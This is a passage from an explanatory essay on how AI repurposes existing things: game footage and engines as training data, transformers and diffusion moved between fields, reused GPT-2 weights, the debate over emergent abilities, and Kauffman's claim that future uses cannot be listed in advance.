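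Labeling 24,966 images took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, which is 514 times faster than labeling images for CamVid. Most of the work was at the start. For all but 333 images, the software had already labeled more than 90% of the area by the time the annotator reached them.

Richter and colleagues tested the images by training a network to label CamVid's real photographs. They measured accuracy by dividing the area where the network's label and the correct label overlap by the total area the two labels cover. If a road covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the overlap is 80 pixels and the total area is 120, so the score is 67%. The table gives the average over 11 types of object.

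| Real photographs in training | Game images in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 367 | None | 65.0% |
| None | All 24,966 | 43.6% |
| A quarter | All 24,966 | 63.9% |
| A third | All 24,966 | 65.2% |
| Half | All 24,966 | 66.5% |
| All 367 | All 24,966 | 68.9% |

Adding game images to the training photographs raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and a third of the photographs plus the game images matched the accuracy of the full set of photographs. But training only on nearly 25,000 game images worked much less well than training on 367 photographs. A game simplifies light and materials, reuses objects and omits the flaws of real cameras, so a network trained only on its images can come to rely on details that real streets lack. Richter and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing four photographs with four game images in each training step, then finishing with photographs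 alone.

On a second dataset, KITTI, the gain was 2.6 points, almost entirely because accuracy for pedestrians rose from 1.0% to 29.7%. Changes in the other ten types of object nearly canceled out. KITTI had only 100 training photographs, so the game may have helped mainly by supplying more examples of pedestrians.

*Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) describes another way to get labels from the same game. The researchers used tools made by hobbyists who modify the game, and replaced its textures with solid colors, one for each of 37 types of object, so that the game rendered the labels directly. The survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several leading models that researchers later tested on the images from Richter's team.

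Researchers have little control over what happens in an ordinary game, so developers of driving simulators often use only a game engine, the software that draws a game's scenes and moves its objects. CARLA, a free simulator released in 2017, runs on Unreal Engine, which Epic Games first developed for a shooting game. CARLA's users can change the weather, add traffic and let a driving program crash any number of times. Richter's co-author Vladlen Koltun also worked on CARLA.

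### Learning from recordings of play

The internet has a vast supply of gameplay videos, but most do not record which buttons the player pressed. In 2022 OpenAI got around this for *Minecraft* by training a model on a smaller collection of videos with recorded actions, then using it to label videos without them, as *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) explains. The model could use footage from both before and after each moment, which makes inferring what the player pressed much easier than predicting the player's next move.

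OpenAI labeled 70,000 hours of video, but only of *Minecraft*. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) covers many games by using videos in which players show a picture of a controller, with each button lighting up as they press it. At first, this was mostly a habit of speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a network to read the on-screen controllers. Its readings matched recorded button presses in 96% of frames.

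Players often do nothing, and a model trained on all the footage learned to do nothing too often, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The researchers also covered the controller shown in the videos, since the model could otherwise have copied the button presses without using the rest of the image. Trained on this footage, NitroGen produces the next 16 controller actions from a single frame.

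To test whether training on other games helps with an unfamiliar one, the researchers left one game out of NitroGen's training data, then trained it on a limited amount of play from that game. They did this for two games, each time comparing NitroGen with an identical network trained only on the new game. In a 3D role-playing game with 30 hours of recordings, NitroGen's success rate was 52% higher in combat and 25% higher in navigation, but only 5% higher on game-specific tasks. These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. NitroGen cannot plan ahead or follow instructions, and its data contain few strategy games because people rarely play them with a controller.

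Companies are now building businesses on such recordings. General Intuition trains models on clips that players upload to its sister company, Medal. It turned down a $500 million offer from OpenAI for its video data, according to Dina (2026) in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*. Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* that investors valued the company at $6.2 billion in September. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, expects players to upload three billion videos a year and says that leading robotics models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company. His figures don't show how much a robot can learn from a shooting game.

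AI developers get game data on different terms. Google DeepMind licensed the games for SIMA 2 and paid players who had given informed consent. Magne and colleagues used publicly available videos by 818 creators. The publisher of *Grand Theft Auto V* allowed non-commercial use of footage from the game under conditions that included not giving away the plot. Worldmodeldata, a British startup, has raised £7 million to make training sets from licensed game data (Dina, 2026, *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games*).

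### Worlds that a model generates

In an ordinary game, programmers write the rules for what happens when a player opens a door. A world model learns to predict this from examples. It takes the recent frames and the player's latest action, generates the next frame, and repeats this many times a second. GameNGen, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, produced a playable imitation of the 1993 shooting game *Doom* this way. Its training data came from another program that had learned to play the original.

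Such models easily lose whatever leaves the screen. The software developer Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, a generated imitation of *Minecraft* from 2024, a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would find a completely new world on looking back. Each frame depended on the one before it, and a frame full of sky did not show the landscape.

GameNGen and Oasis each imitated one game, but Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, could generate a world from a written description or a starting image. The SIMA Team used it to create realistic city scenes and gave SIMA 2 tasks in them, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Gemini again graded the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. SIMA 2's grades rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, which took place in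 natural landscapes where the agent had not practiced. The experiment involved no conventional game or human player, but it is a small first step because the tasks were mainly about getting from one place to another.

The latest version, Genie 4, adds sound and lets users change a world while they are in it. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on November 18, 2026, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists entertainment and agent training among the model's uses, and describes early robotics experiments in which a Gemini model plans a task and Genie 4 simulates it. The page also lists weaknesses that matter for training. Sessions last only a few minutes, objects can change or disappear during a session, and the model has trouble with several independent characters at once.

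MIRA, a model of the car-football game *Rocket League*, generates matching views of a match for four players. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it keeps goals and collisions consistent across them. Access to all four players' actions made its predictions better than those of a single-player version. MIRA learned from 10,000 hours of matches between bots, so it reflects their style of play.

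World models can also transfer controls from a game to realistic scenes. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From Virtual Games to Real-World Play*, trained a model on video without action labels and on labeled recordings from one racing game, *Forza Horizon 5*. The model learned from the game what "turn left" means for a car. Users could steer cars in generated real-world video, as well as bicycles and pedestrians, for which the model had no labeled examples.

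### What carries over from games

Skills carry over most easily between similar games. Researchers tested GameWAM, an agent trained on *Minecraft*, in *VoxeLibre*, another game made of blocks, without further training. It chopped down a tree in 85% of attempts but killed a cow in only 10%, according to *GameWAM* (2026). The researchers chose basic actions and left out menus, which differ too much between the two games.

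*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tested whether skills learned in one type of game help in another. The researchers trained seven models, one on each combination of three types of game (combat, running over obstacles, and dodging), and tested each model on one new game of each type. Models without combat training scored zero in the combat game. In the other two games, models without the relevant training did little better than random play. Training on obstacle courses hurt performance in the dodging game, because the models kept running forward and fell off sooner. The smaller share of dodging data does not by itself explain the drop, since adding combat data reduced that share equally without the same effect.

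*Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar pattern in environments made for AI. Training a model on one game usually gave it limited help with others, and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to training, which can teach a habit that works in one game but is wrong in the next.

These results fit NitroGen's, where the benefit was largest for combat and navigation, which many games share, and smallest for what was unique to the new game. Overlap between the skills seems to matter more than both tasks being games.

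Robots are a harder test of game data, and they are the reason companies pay for it. Game data is also easier to collect than robot data. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 14 people record 335 hours of play in a month, whereas a robot dataset of similar size took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. They trained a small model on about 1,300 hours of play, most of it YouTube video that another model had labeled. The model then learned robot tasks and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, matching or beating models up to seven times larger.

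In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much game training helped a robot model by comparing two copies of it. One copy first trained on 223 hours of play from 20 games, learning to predict the player's next actions and the next second of video. Both copies then had the same robot training on LIBERO. The copy with game training succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 attempts (90.55%), and the other in 1,718 (85.90%).

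The effect varied widely between tasks. Game training improved results on 24 of the 40 tasks, worsened them on 10 and made no difference on 6. Successes at placing two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50, but successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. The copy with game training had also trained for longer, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that other extra training might have helped too. They also acknowledge that their results do not establish a benefit for real robots.

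Evidence from real images is more direct, but it concerns perception rather than action. The street scenes are one example. Another is *SIMS-V* (2025), which reports that training on simulated indoor video raised one model's score on questions about real outdoor photographs by 4.5 points. The same training slightly lowered scores on some other tests.

There is little evidence that playing games makes a model better at unrelated kinds of reasoning, or that skill at such reasoning makes it better at games. Without game training, the Gemini model behind SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2% of the SIMA Team's game tasks, and a larger Gemini model at 7.0%. After training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but they might have been larger if the team had not mixed ordinary Gemini training data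 with the game recordings.

### Games made for people and games made for AI

The four tests for exaptation separate games that AI developers borrowed from worlds that they built themselves:

| Test | Atari games | *Grand Theft Auto V* images | Videos with on-screen controllers | Genie's generated worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier function? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the new one outside the builders' aim? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
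| Did it work at first with little change? | Yes | Yes, once labeled | Yes, once filtered | Does not apply |
| Did enough users take it up? | Yes | Yes, among researchers | Too early to tell | Does not apply |

Atari games gained a new purpose when they were used to train AI, whereas memory foam only gained new customers. The games' makers sold them to entertain people, but a training program has no use for entertainment. One could object that a game still poses a challenge and counts points, as it did for a child, and so only found a new kind of player. But the points that once kept a player interested became the signal that adjusts a network.

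The on-screen controller is an even clearer exaptation. Speedrunners added it so that viewers could follow their technique, and Magne and colleagues used it as labels. The recordings that Google DeepMind and Choi's team paid people to make are not exaptations, because they were made as training data. Unreal Engine is closer to a general-purpose technology, since it draws scenes and moves objects in a driving simulator just as it does in games.

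Games borrowed for AI research usually need some secondary adaptation. To test NitroGen, for instance, researchers wrote software that controls the computer's clock to pause a commercial game while the model chooses its next action.

Popular games also have a drawback as tests, because a model's training data may include writing about them. The SIMA Team chose *Minecraft* partly to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge of the game would help, and *ASKA* partly because it was too recent for Gemini to know well. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark for AI agents, is meant to measure how well an agent learns something new, so it addresses this problem by using unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game to work out its rules and what counts as winning.

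Games made for AI are usually much simpler than commercial ones, which have large budgets because millions of people buy them. Richter and colleagues chose *Grand Theft Auto V* over open-source games for this reason. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied environments had traditionally limited the training of general agents, and proposed generating worlds to address this.

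## AI architectures moved from one field to another

GameNGen, a playable imitation of *Doom*, began as Stable Diffusion, a model trained to generate pictures from written descriptions. Google's researchers reused both its architecture and its trained weights, and retrained it to predict game frames. Other researchers reuse only an architecture and train new weights from scratch. Others leave a trained model unchanged and discover that it can do something nobody had tried. People often treat these three kinds of reuse as the same, although they differ in how much they carry over and how far anyone foresaw the new use.

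### How attention works

The transformer is probably the most widely reused architecture in AI. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw on the rest of a text when processing each word. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", for example, the network has to connect "it" with "cup".

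The network calculates three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To process "it", it multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, number by number, and adds up the products, much as a shader does to light a pixel. Suppose each list has four numbers and the sums are 4 for "cup", 2 for "table" and 0 for "fell", ignoring the other words. The network divides these by the square root of the lists' length, which is 2, so that long lists don't produce huge scores. A formula called softmax then turns the results, 2, 1 and 0, into shares. The share for "cup" is

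$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}=\frac{7.39}{11.11}\approx 67\%$$

"Table" gets 24% and "fell" gets 9%. The output for "it" is a mixture of the three words' values in those proportions. Written for all the words at once, the calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and $d_k$ is the length of each query and key.

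The rows in the attention formula can stand for words, or for pieces of anything else that researchers can split into a series and turn into lists of numbers. The formula ignores the order of the rows, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers to each word's row to mark its position.

### Cutting an image into patches

Comparing every piece of the input with every other is manageable for a sentence, but a 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels and therefore about 2.5 billion pairs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so the same image has only 196 pieces and about 38,000 pairs.

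Each patch has 256 pixels with three color values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix and processes the result like a word. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also gave each patch a learned position marker and added one extra input, whose final output the network uses to label the image. They kept the half of the transformer that processes the input sentence, dropped the half that produces the translation, and otherwise changed as little as they could.

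A convolutional network has some assumptions about images built in, such as that neighboring pixels belong together. The Vision Transformer, which applied the transformer architecture to images with few changes, had to learn almost all of this from examples. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 303 million images, over 200 times as many, the largest version labeled 88.55% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images. It needed about a quarter of the computing time.

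### Proteins and robots

Predicting protein shapes required much more redesign. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. DeepMind kept attention central but built a new network around it. Because two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up next to each other when it folds, DeepMind added a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It also added steps that keep those entries consistent with one another, since the distances between any three points must form a triangle.

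For RT-2, a robot control model from 2023, Google divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, so that a command to a robot arm became a short string of whole numbers. A model that already produced text could then produce commands in the same way. Google also reused the weights of models that had learned from images and text on the web.

### What the 2017 paper planned

The transformer's builders planned its move to images. The last section of *Attention Is All You Need* describes plans to extend the model to "input and output modalities other than text", including images, audio and video. Niki Parmar, one of the paper's eight authors, led work on an image version in 2018 with four of the others, including Jakob Uszkoreit, who later also worked on the Vision Transformer.

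Vaswani and colleagues were right that the Transformer could be extended to images, but less accurate about how. They expected large inputs to need "local, restricted attention", in which each piece is compared only with its neighbors. Parmar's image version used this method. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that such specialized patterns were efficient in theory but took complex engineering to run well on existing chips. By dividing images into patches, they could use ordinary attention, which already suited the hardware.

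"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) included plans to apply the transformer to images, but it did not predict that transformers would overtake convolutional networks, which still dominated computer vision in 2020. It did not mention proteins or robots either, although its phrase "modalities other than text" is broad enough to include them. Calling the transformer's spread a surprise is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the planned use on images or to how well the transformer worked there with so little knowledge of images built in.

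### Diffusion from images to text and robot motion

Diffusion models went in the opposite direction, becoming successful with images before they moved to text. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how order gradually dissolves. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and a network learns to estimate the noise. For one pixel, the mixture might be

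(0.8 × original) + (0.6 × noise)

If the original value is 0.5 and the noise is −1, the network's input is −0.2. With a correct estimate of the noise, the program can recover the 0.5. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

This does not transfer directly to text, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". One solution is to hide words instead of blurring them. The network learns to fill in blanks, then writes a passage by starting with only blanks and filling in several at a time. In 2025 a Chinese team used this method to train LLaDA, a model with eight billion weights, and reported results comparable to those of Meta's similar-sized Llama 3, which writes text one piece at a time. Google DeepMind presented an experimental Gemini model of this kind the same year. The main attraction is speed,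 since the model can fill in many words in one step.

Diffusion was easier to apply to robot movements, because joint positions, like pixel values, are numbers that can be slightly wrong. Diffusion Policy, from 2023, starts with a random series of movements and refines it step by step to suit what the robot's camera shows. NitroGen, the game-playing model, generates its controller actions with a method closely related to diffusion.

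Diffusion is a weak case of exaptation. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed it as a general way to learn the patterns in a dataset, and it still does that when applied to text and robot movements. It is therefore closer to a general-purpose technology.

### Reusing weights that learned from text

The claim that trained weights can move between fields is stronger than the claim that an architecture can, because it implies that what a network learned in one field is useful in another. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme version in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze almost all of GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, including all its attention weights. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position markers, and some numbers that rescale values between steps. For small photographs, they retrained about 0.086% of the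 model's 124 million weights.

Lu and colleagues tested this frozen model on seven tasks, including remembering strings of ones and zeros, evaluating nested lists of operations, labeling images, and sorting proteins by how they fold. On each task, they compared it with a transformer trained entirely on that task. The frozen model scored 38.4% on the lists, against 38% for the fully trained one, and 12.7% on the proteins, against 9%. It scored slightly lower on handwritten digits, 98.0% against 99.1%. Lu and colleagues concluded that a language model learns ways of processing information that don't depend on the kind of data.

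The models being compared sometimes differed in size. On one set of photographs, the frozen model had 36 layers and scored 72.1%, while the model it was compared with had three layers and scored 70.3%. The second model was kept small because larger transformers were hard to train on so few images. A 12-layer frozen model scored 68.2%.

A better control was a frozen transformer with random weights. It scored 91.7% on handwritten digits, about as well as a simple method with no hidden layers. It did worse than the frozen GPT-2 on six of the seven tasks, and both scored perfectly on the seventh, so training on text had helped. The most useful training data depended on the task, though. A frozen model trained on images beat GPT-2 on photographs but scored only 7.5% on proteins.

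The headline result did not survive a replication later that year. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, varied the learning rate, the factor that scales down each correction to the weights. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly all their tasks. That happened to be just below the point at which fully trainable networks failed, and any lower rate would have reversed the ranking on the hardest image task. Rothermel and colleagues gave each network its best rate and got these accuracies:

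| Network | Lists of operations | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All weights trainable, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All weights trainable, trained on text first | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

They also found two errors in the published program for the lists. The program cut sequences of up to 2,000 symbols to 512 and left out the closing brackets, so no network could have solved the long ones.

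The frozen networks did worse on every task. The last row is more favorable to the original idea, since starting from text never did much harm and gained almost six points on the hardest images. Starting from text therefore helps a network with some other kinds of data, provided that later training can change all of its weights.

Researchers have continued to test the idea. *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) reports success with using frozen layers from language models in image networks. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) tests the assumption of a universal model and suggests that transfer depends on how much the two kinds of data have in common. GameNGen, RT-2 and SIMA 2 all inherited weights, which their developers trained further for the new task.

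### Abilities that appear in larger models

Sometimes a language model can do a task that its developers never specifically trained it to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, performance on such a task stays at the level of guessing and then rises sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted the rise.

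One of the examples Wei and colleagues give is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got almost nothing right below 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around ten billion weights did no better than chance, while those with 70 billion or more did much better. The threshold also depends on the model and its data, as the gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA shows, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability has a fixed threshold.

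In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This helped with mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion weights.

### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create most of these jumps by how they score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Five models of increasing size might then perform as follows:

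| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, while the other two show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't really independent, but GPT-3's results had roughly this shape. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they asked many more questions, even the small models got a few sums exactly right, more often than they would by chance.

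Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring also turns a gradual change into a jump. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right one of two options from 45% to 55%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between that probability and 100%, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

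The two sides agreed on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and had found such progress in six BIG-Bench tasks by measuring loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the correct text. They objected that this finding did not let anyone predict when accuracy would rise. Another, practical objection is that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so smooth improvement per digit can produce a real jump in a model's usefulness.

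### Jumps that survive a smooth score

Later researchers found jumps in performance that remain under a better scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results on MMLU and a Chinese exam against each model's loss on its training text. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, and the same turning point appeared with the Brier score.

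Another explanation is chance. Networks start from random weights, and most studies train only one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of different random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most networks either had clearly learned to add longer numbers or clearly had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

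The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. The team also found them in a real language model with half a billion weights, after resetting its last layers in 80 different ways and retraining each version on news and exam questions. Some of these versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while all the models three times as large did. These findings count against both camps, because the jumps are real but the model size at which a jump appears may be largely due to chance.

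Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had saved copies throughout training, with ten random starts for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million weights learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it sooner on average. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave the right answer rose sharply within a short stretch of training.

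The leap coincided with a change in attention. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Before the leap, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous number and another to the number to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention shares of 16 heads from just after the leap and put them into a copy of the model saved just before it, which could then do most of the task. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the obstacle, at least for simple tasks in small models.

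### The debate in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and inside networks during a single training run. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behavior reflect new internal mechanisms.

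Others doubt that each ability is a separate discovery. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the argument that many of them come from one general skill, in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, a model doing a new task is like a computer running a new program.

Prediction can also fail without abrupt jumps. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped abruptly, was noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models improved at predicting text. Changing details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices, could move a task from one group to another.

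Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions by experts and measured how well the models predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps when given them. Using this measurement roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute.

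In the most careful test of prediction, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) published the forecasting rule before training the networks used to test it. The rule predicted when a form of copying would appear, based on the earlier formation of an attention head that looks at the previous word. In 30 small transformers, this head formed about 975 training steps before the copying ability appeared. The rule then gave the right interval for 10 out of 10 new networks with a different design and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

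Howe also built a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason. In that language, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, and it worked again only when combined with a second sign. So far, researchers can forecast when an ability will appear if they already know about it and understand its precursor, but this does not help with an ability nobody has thought of.

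### The four tests, and what experts foresaw

| Test | The transformer, moved to images | GPT-2's weights, moved to images | A new ability in an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier function? | Yes, translation | Yes, predicting text | Yes, predicting text |
| Was the new one outside the builders' aim? | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Did it work at first with little change? | Yes, given enough data | Yes, but not well | Yes |
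| Did enough users take it up? | Yes | Not with frozen weights | Yes, for many abilities |

The transformer's use for images fails the second test, and its use for proteins passes only if one ignores its builders' broader plan. GPT-2's weights are a better example of exaptation, but like the graphics cards of 2004, they worked too poorly in their new role for many people to want them.

The debate over emergence often blurs the difference between a new model with a new ability and a new use for an existing model. When a large model can add and a small one can't, no component has changed its function, because these are two separate models. Chain-of-thought prompting fits the definition of exaptation better, since people found a new use for an existing model by changing only what they typed. Even then, the ability may already have had a use during training. Text on the web contains worked sums,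 so a model that can do arithmetic predicts such text better, and training may have favored the skill for that reason.

Few experts wrote down what they expected before these changes happened. The plan in the 2017 paper is one such record, and it is some evidence that the change was not a surprise. There seems to be no similar record for reused weights, and the most surprising part of that finding turned out to be wrong.

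The clearest mistaken expectation was that a new ability might require a different kind of model, when a larger one was enough. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training method might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design as GPT-3, about three times as many weights and roughly eight times the training compute.

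Forecasts can also go wrong because developers change how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict the abilities of models released half a year later by comparing older and newer models' answers to easy tests. The method generally worked, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of early 2025 reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length.

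## The claim that future uses cannot be listed in advance

Howe's rule cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman believes that a similar limit applies to organisms and inventions of every kind. Since his book *Investigations* (2000), he has argued that nobody can list in advance all the uses a tool, a protein or an organ might have. He calls these uses "unprestatable". According to Andriani and colleagues, his reason is that uses arise from interactions between an object, its users and its surroundings, and nobody can define how many such interactions there are.

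### The screwdriver

Kauffman and his co-authors often explain the idea with a screwdriver. Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, mention driving in a screw, wedging a door open and opening a can of paint. Somebody could tie the screwdriver to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent the spear to local people for 5% of the catch. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, add scratching one's back and propping up plywood to keep the rain off a wet oil painting. They ask whether the number of uses is 17, 213 or infinite, and answer that it is indefinite.

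The argument has four steps:

1. What people can do with an object depends on their surroundings and their goals. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit a wire in 1265.
2. The uses have no natural order and no definite number, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. No procedure can therefore list them all.
4. Nobody can therefore state the full range of possibilities in advance, or give probabilities for them.

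Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the biological version of this claim in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. The swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps some fish from sinking or rising, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every new use that evolution might find for parts of the human body in the next three million years. They expect everyone to say no, since nobody could name all the future environments or know when the list was complete. This part of the argument relies on a shared and reasonable intuition.

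Kauffman contrasts such cases with coin tosses in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009). We can't predict the result of 10,000 tosses, but we can easily calculate the odds because we can describe all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. He says we can't do this for future uses because we can't list the possible outcomes.

Felin and colleagues apply the argument to business. Economists often picture entrepreneurs as searching through more options than anyone could compare. Felin and colleagues object that this makes the problem sound like a shortage of computing power. A faster computer could compare more options, but somebody would first have to list them.

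### What a complete list would need

Thalidomide illustrates the first step. A list of its uses written in 1956, when it went on sale, could not have included helping people with AIDS, because doctors had not yet identified that disease.

The second step is weaker. Things can be listed without having a natural order, as on a shopping list. Somebody who knows that an engine block is heavy and has hard corners could work out that it can hold down paper and crack coconuts, although Kauffman and Roli are right that the second use cannot be deduced from the first. Physical properties also limit what people can do with an object. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* reports that people see one set of possible actions for objects smaller than a human body and another set for larger ones.

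The third step is false if taken literally. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Given an impossible amount of time, a short program could print them all, including every use that can be described in 20 of those words. Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar idea, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and reply that a string of letters means something only to a reader with the right experience. People in 1265 had the letters for "short circuit", for example, but the phrase would have meant nothing to them. Kauffman and Roli add that new uses may need symbols that do not exist yet.

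The printout would therefore be complete but useless, because nothing in it separates real uses from nonsense. A more defensible third step is that no procedure can pick out all the real uses in advance.

### A mathematical test

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, asks the related question of whether anyone can say in advance which features of a physical system an observer will need to track. He represents a description of a system as a way of grouping its detailed states, so that states in the same group count as identical. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. The number of groupings grows very fast, but a computer could in principle list every description of any finite system. If the system also follows fixed rules, it must eventually repeat itself, so the computer could find out which features ever matter.

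For infinite systems, however, no list of finite descriptions can cover every possible grouping of their states. Palessandro warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because most of those groupings have no physical meaning.

His main result concerns a system for which the complete list is available. The system has an endless row of hidden switches, each set to 0 or 1, and one visible display. At each step it may copy one switch to the display. To predict the display, an observer needs to know only the switches that the system is about to copy. If it copies them in order, anyone can say when each switch will matter.

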